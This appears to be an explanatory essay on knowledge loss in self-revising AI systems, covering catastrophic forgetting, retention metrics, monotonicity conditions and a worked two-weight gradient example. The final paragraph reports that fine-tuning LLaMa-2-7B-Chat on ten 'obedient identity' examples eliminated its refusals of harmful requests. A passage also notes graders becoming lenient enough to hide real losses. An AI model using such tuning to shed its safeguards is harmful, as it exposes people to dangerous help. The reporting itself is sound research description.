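# Knowledge loss in self-revising AI systems, and what it would take for quality never to decrease

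## What does it mean for an AI system to revise itself and lose knowledge?

A self-revising AI system is one whose own outputs or decisions lead to lasting changes in its weights, memory, instructions, skills or code. Each such change is a revision, which produces a new version of the system. Revisions are nearly always meant to improve the system, but it may solve a task on Monday, revise itself overnight and fail the same task on Tuesday. Knowledge loss occurs when an ability or a piece of information that was usable before a revision is no longer usable after it. Developers would like a guarantee that quality never decreases from one version to the next. Whether anyone can give one depends on what "quality" covers and what happens during each revision.

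Most AI systems do not revise themselves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional practice, in which developers train a model, freeze it and then run it unchanged. In a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, they freeze the weights, a very long list of numbers. Training compares the model's predictions with the actual next words in example texts and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each fact the model learns depends on many weights, each of which also helps store many other facts.

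The measure of error is called the loss, so a low loss is good. The term has nothing to do with losing knowledge. A task is a piece of work whose results can be judged good or bad, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. A task distribution is the mix of tasks a system encounters, including how often each kind occurs. An average score is always an average over some task distribution.

Most people use a model through a harness, which is the instructions, memory, tools and control code that turn text prediction into useful work. For example, the harness for one company's coding assistant gives it standing instructions, lets it open files and run tests, and loads a page of notes that the assistant wrote after earlier jobs, such as "the payment tests fail unless the database is running". The assistant rewrites this page after every job, so its behavior changes even though its weights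 stay the same.

### What a system can revise

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an experimental study of agents that adapt over time, divides such changes into four kinds.

- Weights: the assistant collects its own repairs that passed the tests, and a nightly job trains the model on them.
- Memory: the assistant adds, edits or deletes lines on its page of notes.
- Skills: the assistant writes a script that upgrades the database, saves it under a name and calls it the next time.
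- Workflow or code: the assistant changes the steps it follows, or the program that runs it.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give an example of a workflow change. A coding agent identifies its habit of submitting untested patches, writes an instruction to run the tests before every submission, tries the instruction on held-out coding tasks, and keeps it if it helps. A reminder that applied only to the current patch would not count as a revision, because it would leave no lasting change in the system. For the same reason, reasoning longer or making more attempts at one problem is not a revision. Niu and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that change a system's state from methods that only use more computation on an answer.

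An AI system can also revise how it revises itself. In a variant of the same example, the agent changes the rule that selects which of its past attempts go into training. In another, it changes the procedure that produces such rules. Pu and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that revise and reuse this procedure. People may still approve each change in such systems. A system can also lose knowledge without any of this recursion, for example through a careless edit to a page of notes.

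### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Psychologists encountered the problem first. In the 1980s many of them used small neural networks to model human memory, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) tried to teach one arithmetic in roughly the order children learn it. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes their network, which had 28 input units to encode two digits and an operation, 50 units in the middle, and 24 output units for the answer. When McCloskey and Cohen drew addition problems at random from the whole set, the network learned them all.

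Next they trained the network on the ones (1 + 1, 1 + 2, 9 + 1 and so on) until it made no mistakes, and then on the twos alone. A single run through the twos cut accuracy on the ones from 100% to 57%, and another run cut it to 30%. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of this research, reports that accuracy fell to about 1% within ten trials and to zero by the fifteenth. Lack of capacity cannot explain this, since the same network had learned all the sums when they were mixed together. Training on the twos had changed the weights that the ones depended on.

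*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reports similar results for networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and they sometimes became worse at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones with more learning. Ratcliff tried several variants of the model, including one with memories in place from the start, but none solved the problem.

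Catastrophic forgetting is a severe fall in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks, caused by training on later ones. The name distinguishes it from ordinary human forgetting. French contrasts the networks with volunteers who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers' memory of the old pairs faded gradually.

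Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the arithmetic experiment with two separate sets of 16 sums. After training on the twos, the network got only about two of the 16 ones right. If it had mastered all the twos by then, having known none before, its total across both sets rose from 16 to about 18 out of 32. An overall score can therefore rise despite a severe loss, so it matters whether "never decrease" refers to one total or to every task separately.

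Forgetting is part of the wider problem of continual learning, which means learning from a sequence of tasks or data without retraining from scratch on everything seen so far. A network can also suffer loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn new things. The blog essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes catastrophic forgetting as later learning damaging earlier learning, and loss of plasticity as earlier learning interfering with later learning. A coding assistant that has lost plasticity might keep every old skill but need far more examples than before to learn a new programming language. It would still satisfy a rule that quality must never decrease, as would a system that had stopped learning altogether.

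The old experiments on a network with 50 middle units are good evidence that the order of training alone can destroy knowledge, but they don't reliably indicate how much a modern language model will lose. The same essay points out that developers train language models in several stages on very different material, which would hardly work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger models, and models with broad earlier training, forget less. The essay concludes that scale and pretraining have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

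### Four reasons why a score can fall

Suppose the coding assistant solved 80 of 100 test jobs last week and solves 74 today, after it rewrote its notes. The lower score may not mean that it forgot six things.

The rewrite may have erased information. If the line about the database was deleted and nobody kept a copy, the assistant will have to work it out again. Erasure is harder to establish when knowledge is stored in a network's weights, because nobody can tell by reading the weights whether a fact is missing. Researchers instead test how much training the network needs to relearn an old task. If it needs as much as it would for a comparable new task, little useful knowledge of the old one was left.

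A system can also lose access to information it still stores. For example, the line about the database may be on page nine of its notes, while the harness loads only the first three pages. Hetherington and Seidenberg found a similar effect in a network's weights. They took the network that had apparently forgotten the ones and trained it on a mixture of ones and threes, which were new to it. After three passes, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3%, and over the first 25 passes the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control run showed that the two sets were equally easy to learn from scratch, so the advantage must have come from something that survived the training on twos.

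They concluded that the interference was less catastrophic than it looked. French accepts this finding but reports that later work found forgetting that was not "shallow" in this way. Both erasure and lost access count as knowledge loss, because in both cases the assistant fails at a job it used to do. A better search through the notes or a little retraining can restore access, but erased information has to be recovered from a backup or learned again.

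A correction can also lower the assistant's test score. Say the company upgrades a software library, and the assistant replaces its note on the old version with one on the new. A test that still expects the old answer will now mark the assistant's correct answer wrong. Keeping the old belief would have been worse. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) illustrates this with a project in which the component that proposed changes output a claim, based on its own history, that a repaired model was not in service, although every record from the current round showed that it was. But if one customer still runs the old library, the old note is still true for that customer, and replacing it loses correct knowledge.

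Finally, the test itself may have changed, with harder jobs, a different mix of jobs or stricter grading. Grading can also become more lenient, which can hide a real loss. Pu and colleagues cite work in which graders became more permissive without any gain in ability. Their remedy is to keep frozen copies of earlier versions and score the same copies under both the old and the new grader. Scores also vary by chance, since a language model may solve a job on one attempt and fail it on the next.

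A sensible first step for the coding assistant's developers is to run last week's saved version several times on today's test. If it also scores about 74, the rewrite did not cause the drop. If it still scores 80, they can list the jobs that went from solved to unsolved and check whether the expected answers are still correct. For the jobs whose answers are, they can paste the relevant old note directly into the assistant's instructions. If the assistant then solves the job, it failed before because it lacked the note, and the developers can search the current notes to learn whether the note was deleted or the assistant failed to retrieve it.

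### Why the question is pressing now

Developers who train a system once and freeze it can check for forgetting before release. A system that revises itself can forget at every revision, and later revisions build on any earlier damage. Pu and colleagues survey such systems, including SICA, a coding agent from 2025 that edits its own program, instructions and tools. Over 15 edits, its success rate on 50 real software problems rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. Another system in the survey, Hyperagents, also edits the component that proposes its edits, and its developers ran it for 100 rounds of search.

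A system can also lose knowledge when its task stays the same, whereas in the arithmetic experiments the task changed. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes language models that train on their own output, improve for a while and then get worse on the measure they were training to improve. Catastrophic forgetting is therefore one of several causes of knowledge loss.

Expert opinion on forgetting has changed within about a year. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) listed catastrophic forgetting among the issues the field still had to address. Pu and colleagues list "capability forgetting", in which a system gets better at newly targeted tasks while abilities it already had get worse, first among established failure modes. They caution that the evidence establishes such failures only in the settings researchers have tested, and that nobody yet knows how common they are or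 whether they fade with time. The tests so far are also short compared with ordinary use. A coding assistant that rewrites its notes after each of ten jobs a day would reach 100 revisions in ten days.

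## What exactly is supposed never to decrease?

Anyone who promises that a system will never get worse has to specify which quantity must not fall and which earlier version is the baseline. Researchers have defined several such conditions, and a single revision can satisfy one and break another.

Take the coding assistant again, with a fixed list of 100 test jobs. Let S(t) be the set of jobs that version t solves, and Q(t) that version's score. In the simplest case, Q(t) is the number of jobs in S(t). More generally, each job has a weight reflecting how often it comes up or how serious a failure would be, and Q(t) is the total weight of the solved jobs.

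### Totals and single tasks

Aggregate monotonicity is the condition that the score never falls:

Q(t+1) ≥ Q(t) for every version t.

Aggregate monotonicity is easy to check because it needs only one number per version, but that number doesn't show which jobs the version solves. Suppose version 1 solves 60 of the 100 jobs, and version 2 solves 50 of those 60 plus 15 others. The score has risen from 60 to 65, so aggregate monotonicity holds, even though version 2 fails ten jobs that version 1 solved.

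Per-task retention rules this out. It requires every job that one version solves to stay solved in the next:

S(t) ⊆ S(t+1) for every version t.

Version 2 breaks this condition ten times. Whether it also breaks aggregate monotonicity depends on the weights, and counting every job equally is itself a choice of weights. If the ten lost jobs are database repairs that customers need twice as often as anything else, each should count double. Version 1 then scores 50 + 2 × 10 = 70 and version 2 still scores 65, so the revision loses five points instead of gaining five. The revision lowers the total whenever each lost job has a weight above 1.5.

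Per-task retention is equivalent to aggregate monotonicity under every possible weighting. If no job is lost, the total weight of the solved jobs cannot fall, whatever the weights are. If even one job is lost, the total falls under a weighting that puts almost everything on that job. A developer who cannot predict which jobs will matter therefore has good reason to want per-task retention. A developer who can predict this may be willing to lose ten rare jobs to gain 15 common ones.

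For factual knowledge, there is a strong case for checking each item individually. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. The paper compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after training, and counts losses and gains separately.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, report a real case much like the worked example. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on 256 medical exam questions, and tested it before and after on four unrelated sets of 512 questions each. On average, about 73 of its 2,048 answers (3.56%) changed from right to wrong and about 74 (3.61%) changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points. A developer who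 looked only at the average accuracy would conclude that the training had not affected the model's other abilities.

### Old tasks and new tasks

A single total also mixes old work with new. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* separates them. An agent meets a series of task distributions, say Python repairs, then database repairs, then work in a new programming language. When it revises itself for the new language, the condition looks only at the earlier kinds of work:

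Σ αᵢ Lᵢ(new version) ≤ Σ αᵢ Lᵢ(old version).

Here Lᵢ is the average loss on the i-th earlier distribution, and the weights αᵢ add up to one. If the left side is larger, the paper calls the result capability erosion. The agent cannot make up for getting worse at its old work by doing well in the new language.

Gains on one kind of old work can still make up for losses on another. Suppose loss is the failure rate, and failures on Python repairs fall from 20% to 14% while failures on database repairs rise from 10% to 16%. The equally weighted average stays at 15%, so the condition holds. With 70% of the weight on databases, the average rises from 13% to 15.4% and the condition fails. The list of earlier distributions also grows at every stage, so the agent could get steadily worse at Python for years if it kept improving at enough of the later work.

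Loss and failure rate can also diverge because loss is usually the finer measure. If a model's probability for the right answer falls from 51% to 49%, its loss hardly changes, but it may now choose the wrong answer.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) sets a separate condition for each earlier task. The method stores some examples of each task and requires that the average loss on those examples be no higher than it was before the current task began. Improvement on one task therefore cannot offset damage to another, although within a task, gains on some examples can still offset losses on others. The condition covers only the stored examples. In one experiment, a network learned 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes through the data for each version, its test accuracy on the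 earlier versions ended about two percentage points lower, on average, than when it had first learned them.

### Which earlier version to compare with

If the rules allow no drop in score, comparing each version with its predecessor is enough, because a score that never drops from one version to the next never falls below any earlier score. But test scores vary by chance, so developers usually tolerate small drops, and then it matters a great deal which earlier version they compare against.

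Suppose the assistant starts at 80 points and loses 0.9 points in each of 20 revisions. If the rule is that no version may score more than one point below its predecessor, every revision passes and the assistant falls 18 points to 62. If the rule is instead that no version may score more than one point below the best so far, the first revision passes at 0.9 points below the best, but the second fails at 1.8 points below. In general, a tolerance of δ against the predecessor allows a loss of up to nδ over n revisions, while the same tolerance against the best version allows a total loss of at most δ.

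Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, a framework for monitoring systems that repeatedly improve their own work, define regression in this way. Let Q_max be the highest quality that the system reached before cycle c. A regression occurs when

Q(c) < Q_max − δ,

and the regression risk is the probability of this event, given all the scores up to cycle c − 1. A developer can then require that the risk stay below some limit. (The framework's experiments belong with acceptance tests, further on.)

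SAHOO also tracks how far a system's behavior has drifted by comparing each version with the first, because step-by-step comparisons can hide a slow cumulative change. For quality, however, the first version is a poor reference once a system has improved. An assistant that climbs from 60 points to 78 and then loses 0.9 points in each of 20 revisions is back at 60, having lost its whole gain without ever scoring below its first version.

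### How certain the promise has to be

Each of these conditions can hold surely, with high probability or on average, and the published versions differ in which they use. Per-task retention, written as a relation between sets, must hold surely, because one lost task breaks it. The condition in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* averages over tasks but applies to every revision. The SAHOO definition is probabilistic. Aggregate monotonicity comes in all three forms. A developer can make it hold surely for the score on a fixed test by rejecting every revision that lowers that score. For jobs the assistant has yet to see, the test is only a sample, so it can at most show that the condition holds with high probability or on average.

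The first source of chance is the testing. The assistant might have a 90% chance of solving each of 100 jobs. If a developer runs every job once, copies the assistant without changing anything, and runs every job again, an average of nine jobs will go from solved to unsolved. The chance that none does is about one in 12,000, so an exact copy of the system would almost always fail per-task retention taken literally. The requirement makes sense only if it applies to success rates over repeated runs, for instance that no job's success rate falls by more than five percentage points. A developer can confirm this only with high probability.

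Noise also distorts comparisons with the best version so far. Suppose the assistant's true success rate stays at 70% on every job. Its measured score will vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the highest of 20 such scores will typically be 78 or 79. The current version will then seem to have lost eight or nine points even though nothing has changed. Developers can avoid this by saving the best version and rerunning it alongside the new one, instead of relying on an old score that may have been lucky.

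Revisions are also partly random, so a guarantee about the average change can be very weak. Suppose each revision has a 90% chance of gaining two points and a 10% chance of losing ten. The average gain is 0.8 points, so aggregate monotonicity holds on average, but the chance of at least one ten-point loss over 20 revisions is 88%.

The chance of avoiding harm altogether shrinks as revisions accumulate. If each revision is 99% likely to be harmless and the revisions are independent, the chance that 100 of them are all harmless is only 37%. The coding assistant would make that many in ten days. For a developer to be 95% sure that none of the 100 does harm, each must be about 99.95% likely to be harmless.

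Evidence from agents suggests that rare large losses are a realistic worry. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested agents that update their stored memories or skills while trading in simulated markets. Each agent practiced one kind of market twice, then three other kinds. The researchers gave it the same held-out test before and after those three and recorded any fall in its score, counting a rise as zero. Because scores also vary by chance, they subtracted the losses of an agent that never updated anything.

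Of the nine methods compared with this baseline, only SkillOpt lost more on average, by 0.528 points on the benchmark's scale. Its worst 10% of cases lost an average of 5.204 points more than the baseline's worst 10%. That tenth contributes 0.520 points to the overall average, which is nearly all of the excess. For someone who runs a single copy of such an agent, these worst cases matter more than the average.

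### How researchers measure losses

The most common measure in continual learning is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in the form most later work uses. A system learns tasks 1 to T in order. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j just after it has learned task i. Backward transfer is the average, over all tasks except the last, of

R(T, i) − R(i, i),

that is, accuracy at the end minus accuracy just after learning. Suppose an assistant scores 90% on Python after learning it and 80% on databases after learning those. Once it has learned a third kind of work, it scores 70% on Python and 85% on databases. The differences are −20 and +5 points, so backward transfer is −7.5 points. A negative value means that later learning has done net harm to earlier tasks.

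Requiring backward transfer to be at least zero is a weak condition, because improvement on one old task can offset damage to another. The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose harness changes over time, weights each group of tasks by its size. If an agent loses 30 points on a group of ten tasks and gains five on a group of 90, the average change is −12.5 points unweighted and +1.5 points weighted.

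Backward transfer also ignores changes in accuracy between learning a task and the end of training. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network whose accuracy on its first task is 0.7 just after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as it learns three more tasks. Backward transfer compares 0.5 with 0.7, which gives a fall of 0.2. They propose comparing the final accuracy with the best earlier one, 0.8, which gives a fall of 0.3. This is the best-so-far comparison applied to one task at a time. As *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) notes, this measure of forgetting is always at least as large as the loss backward transfer shows, because the best accuracy since learning a task cannot be lower than the accuracy just after learning it.

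Measuring from the best past result takes a lot of computation. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to language models with an external memory that changes after every question. Finding the best past result exactly would mean rerunning each old question with every later state of the memory, which comes to about half a million runs for 1,000 questions. The paper tests at selected checkpoints instead. This can understate forgetting but not overstate it, because it misses any answer that a system learned and lost again between two checkpoints. Even so, the paper reports that many memory methods with strong overall accuracy had forgotten a significant part of what they once got right.

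The simplest measure for comparing two versions of a system is the negative flip rate. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define it as the share of all test items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the worked example it is ten out of 100, or 10%. A rate of zero means per-task retention holds on the test items. The change in accuracy is the share of items gained minus the share lost, here 15% minus 10%, so a developer cannot work out either share from accuracy alone.

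They compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both got 78.3% of the test pictures right, but they differed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one with the other would therefore break about 5.2% of the cases while leaving the average unchanged. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate of 3%. A developer can bring the rate down to zero without improving anything by keeping the old version.

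The new networks in these examples were trained separately from the old ones, so no earlier learning was overwritten. The flips happened because each new network made a different set of arbitrary errors. Yan and colleagues therefore also divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. For the coding assistant, the expected rate is the 60% of tasks that version 1 solved times the 35% that version 2 failed, or 21%. The actual rate of 10% is a little under half of that.

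The negative flip rate can understate losses in poor systems, which have few correct answers to lose. A system that solves five jobs out of 100 and later fails all five has a negative flip rate of only 5%. Cho and colleagues instead report Retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. Retention would be 0% for this system and 83% for the coding assistant, which still solved 50 of the 60 jobs it had solved before.

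One of their experiments shows how much the measures can differ for the same revision. After they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a new language task, its accuracy on that task rose by about ten points. Its average accuracy on four older test sets fell by only about two points, but on the worst-affected set it fell by almost ten. Across the four sets, the model got wrong about one in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

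A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test may get a question right before training and wrong afterward, with no change in what it knows. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that were right by luck before training, multiply it by the error rate after training, and subtract the result from the measured losses. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 80% before and after gets about 6.7% of the questions right by luck, so the correction subtracts 6.7% × 20%, or about 1.3%.

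That is probably an underestimate. The formula assumes that the questions a model guesses on before training are unrelated to those it guesses on afterwards, but a model that does not know an answer before training will probably still not know it afterwards. If it made new guesses on the same questions, three quarters of its lucky answers would become wrong, and it would seem to lose 5% of its answers without forgetting anything. Small negative flip rates on multiple-choice tests are therefore weak evidence of knowledge loss.

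### Proofs that assume nothing is lost

Theoretical papers sometimes state that a system's abilities only grow, but they may not prove it. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) considers a series of ever larger systems. Each solves a set of tasks, and its utility is the probability that it solves a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The main theorem states that the gains in utility from further expansions must shrink towards zero.

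The argument starts from an assumption called capability preservation, under which the generative model and the valid reasoning that solved a task remain available in the next system. Each system therefore solves everything its predecessor solved, so utility never falls. Since utility also cannot exceed one, gains must shrink. In effect, the paper assumes that each solved task stays solved and derives from this that aggregate utility never decreases.

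Without the premise the theorem fails, because a revision can then lose more tasks than it gains, and a system could alternate between 60% and 65% forever. Even the premise is not enough for the proof, since a larger system may still have the old reasoning available but choose a worse approach, much as the coding assistant may fail to load a note that is still in its files. Majumdar presents the premise as natural for systems that grow by adding capacity. It is in doubt for systems that overwrite their own weights or notes, and the 73 answers that Qwen3-4B lost are counterexamples to it.

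In *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, Taşkesen (2026) builds retention into a definition. A learner starts with some basic concepts and rules about prerequisites. For example, someone who grasps addition and rows of objects can grasp multiplication. At each step the model adds the newly reachable concepts to the ones the learner already has, and it never removes any. Taşkesen deliberately leaves out forgetting and the revision of beliefs because the paper is about how fast a teacher can bring a learner to a target. Neither paper is evidence that real systems keep what they know.

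### Scores and understanding

All the measures so far rely on a list of test items, and a system can keep a perfect record on that list while its understanding gets worse. In the simplest case, an assistant saves its answers to the 100 test jobs and looks them up. It would then satisfy every condition above, even if it could no longer repair a program it had never seen.

Testing on new items of the same kind helps, but it may not be enough. Lin and colleagues tested their trading agents on new episodes that resembled the practice ones, and on episodes where the market information came in a different form or the opponents behaved differently. On the similar episodes, agents using SkillOpt scored 0.763 points above the agent that never updated, but on the altered ones they scored 0.273 points below it. When the researchers switched off the agents' stored skills during testing, the SkillOpt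 scores hardly changed. Agents using another method, SkillBoost, beat the agent that never updated on both kinds of episode and did clearly worse without their stored skills, which is much better evidence that they had learned something general.

Taşkesen's model suggests a subtler problem. In that model, understanding something means having the concepts that make further concepts reachable. Suppose, though the model's rules don't allow it, that a pupil who can multiply forgets how rows of objects relate to multiplication. The pupil still passes every multiplication test, and the loss shows only when a lesson on area relies on the missing idea. A coding assistant could likewise keep a script that upgrades the database but lose its notes on why the steps come in that order. It would still pass the upgrade test, and the loss would show only when a customer needed a slightly different upgrade.

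A list of tests also leaves things out. *CapTrack* (2026) measured a wide range of behavior in language models after further training, including training for legal work. The models' underlying competence declined most in handling other languages, where Llama models fell by up to 29.4%. Gemma models became 18.5% worse at covering what a good response should include. A developer who tested only legal questions in English would miss both declines. Tests of agents leave out even more, because most benchmarks reset the agent between tasks, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* calls retention the most neglected part of agent evaluation. One definition of forgetting, discussed below with learning theory, needs no list of tasks because it is based on inconsistency in a learner's own predictions.

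A falling score can also mislead. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for programming sometimes answered a question about a US president and then continued with computer code, which made the answer hard for the grading program to extract. Showing such a model a few examples of the expected format partly solved the problem. These failures strictly count as losses under per-task retention, and they matter to a customer who needs a usable answer, but they are weak evidence of what the model knows about presidents. The conditions also assume that the correct answers stay the same from one version to the next. Some revisions rightly change the standard by which people judge the answers, and that case needs separate treatment.

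## Why does learning something new damage what a network already knew?

Training on a new task can worsen a network's performance on an old one because both tasks depend on the same weights, and ordinary training adjusts those weights using only the new task's error. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens.

### A model with two weights

The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 1 on the input (1, 0), and task B requires an output of 0 on the input (1, 1). Suppose training on A has left the weights (w₁, w₂) at (1, 0). The model then outputs 1 on both inputs, which is right for A and wrong for B.

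Let the loss on each task be half the squared error, so B's loss is 0.5. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. In this model each entry is the error times the input that the weight multiplies. For B that is 1 × 1 in both places, so the gradient is (1, 1). Gradient descent, the standard training method, multiplies the gradient by a step size, also called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a step size of 0.5, one step gives

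(1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5).

The model now outputs 0 on B's input, as it should. On A's input it outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

Yet the weights (1, −1) solve both tasks. Lowering w₂ from 0 to −1 and leaving w₁ alone would have fixed B without harming A, because w₂ doesn't affect the output for A's input. But B's error depends equally on both weights, and B's loss contains no information about w₁'s role in A, so gradient descent split the correction evenly between them. The model had the capacity for both tasks, so the damage came from the path that training took.

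This step breaks per-task retention because A went from solved to unsolved. Aggregate monotonicity still holds if the score is the equally weighted total loss, which fell from 0.5 to 0.125. The total would have risen only if A counted more than four times as much as B.

A third task, C, requires an output of 0 on (1, 0). Task A requires 1 on the same input, so no weights can satisfy both, whatever the training method. The model can do both tasks only if its input also identifies the task. With a third input that is 1 for task C and 0 otherwise, the weights (1, −1, −1) solve all three tasks. A coding assistant has the same problem when two customers run different versions of a library. It can answer both correctly only if its harness supplies the version.

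### Similar tasks and the order they come in

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out the theory behind examples like this one, for linear models with more weights than any one task needs. Training such a model on a task until the error is zero moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the task, as in the move from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) when the model learns B. If some set of weights solves every task, these moves never take the model further from it, but they can make the model worse at a task it had already solved. In the example, the distance to (1, −1), which solves both tasks, falls from 1 to about 0.71, while the error on A rises from 0 to 0.5.

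If training then alternates between the two tasks, the error on A after each return to B halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. The damage after one pass through each task depends on the angle between their inputs. It is zero at 0 or 90 degrees and greatest at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1). After many repetitions, small angles cause the most damage, because each return to a nearly identical task corrects so little.

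Gradual change between tasks can cause more forgetting than sudden change. Suppose that each new task's input is rotated 9 degrees from the last, in the same direction each time, and that one set of weights solves all the tasks. Learning each new task brings the model only 1.2% closer to that joint solution. After ten rotations, the inputs have turned 90 degrees, and the error on the first task is 88% of the model's starting distance from the joint solution. A single 90-degree rotation would have caused no error on the first task. Evron and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this construction to prove that forgetting can come arbitrarily close to the maximum as the sequence gets longer.

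They also prove that average forgetting shrinks towards zero when a fixed set of tasks repeats in a cycle or in random order. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) extends this to randomly ordered tasks that never repeat. These guarantees hold for linear models and only when a joint solution exists. The guarantees may also be of little use to a self-revising assistant, because its jobs on one day tend to resemble those of the day before, which is closer to the slowly turning sequence than to a random one.

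### The general formula

The same reasoning applies to any network if the step is small. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss and η the step size, so that training moves the weights by −ηg. Let s be the gradient of the old task's loss at the same point. A Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives

change in old loss ≈ −η s·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

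Here s·g means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction, and gᵀHg is large when the step follows a sharply curving direction. If the old task was at a minimum, its slope s is zero and only the curvature term remains:

change in old loss ≈ (η²/2) gᵀHg.

Task A's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)². Its second derivative with respect to w₁ is 1, and it does not depend on w₂. With g = (1, 1), gᵀHg is therefore 1, and the formula gives a rise of 0.5²/2 = 0.125. This exactly equals the actual loss because A's loss is quadratic. In a real network, the formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the step gets longer.

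Smaller steps would not have prevented the damage to task A, because they lead to the same point, (0.5, −0.5). After the first step, A's loss is no longer at its minimum, so the slope term adds to the damage.

The slope term can also be negative, in which case new learning repairs old knowledge. Suppose the model with weights (0.5, −0.5) now learns task D, which requires an output of 2 on (1, −1). It outputs 1, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (−1, 1). One step of size 0.5 takes the weights to (1, −1), which solves A, B and D, so the model recovers task A without further training on it.

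*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* states the one-step curvature result as a formal proposition and applies the same idea to agents that revise their workflows, skills or memory. For these agents, the formula is only an analogy. A page of notes has no gradient or curvature, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how much damage deleting a line will do.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive an upper limit on the damage from a whole course of training. The limit is half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared distance the weights have moved. In the two-weight example it is 0.25, twice the true figure. They tested the idea on networks that learned to recognise digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. Some training settings, such as dropout, which switches off random units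 during training, favor minima where the loss is flat. Using such settings mattered more when the network learned the old task than when it learned the new one. Their measure of forgetting was 1.6 with the settings on for both tasks, 4.8 with them off for the second task only, 12.5 with them off for the first only, and 19.4 with them off for both.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the expansion to language models. Pretraining, the long first stage on broad text, usually leaves the slope small, so forgetting depends mainly on the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, the later training on narrower material. Developers may not know that direction during pretraining.

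The assumption that the network starts at a minimum of the old task's loss can fail in practice. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) measured the slope and curvature terms in an image classifier. When forgetting was fast, curvature accounted for 77% of the damage. When it was slow, the slope accounted for 57% of the damage. The slope was also the better predictor of forgetting in that setting, with a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.17 for curvature, though even 0.43 leaves much unexplained. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) found that forgetting varied greatly with the choice of second task. It also found that the size of the second task's gradient at the old solution, which can be measured at the start of training on that task, correlated strongly with how much the network went on to forget.

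### Erased or out of reach?

A network's loss on an old task can rise even when the knowledge is still there. Doubling the output of the two-weight model at (0.5, −0.5), for example, would restore A and leave B solved. In 1989, the speed with which Hetherington and Seidenberg's arithmetic network relearned the ones suggested that larger networks also keep knowledge they seem to have lost. Recent experiments have tested this in language models.

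Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented biographies to control exactly what a model knew. They trained a model on 100,000 of these people, each with six details such as a birthday and an employer, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

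To test whether the facts were still in the model, Zheng and colleagues copied it at many points during training, briefly retrained each copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining could restore a copy's ability to answer such questions, but it could not supply the answers to the test half. Accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for copies from the end of training. They call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task.

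They report a similar case in LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, a model with safety training. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the safety training survived, because refusing is one general habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch.

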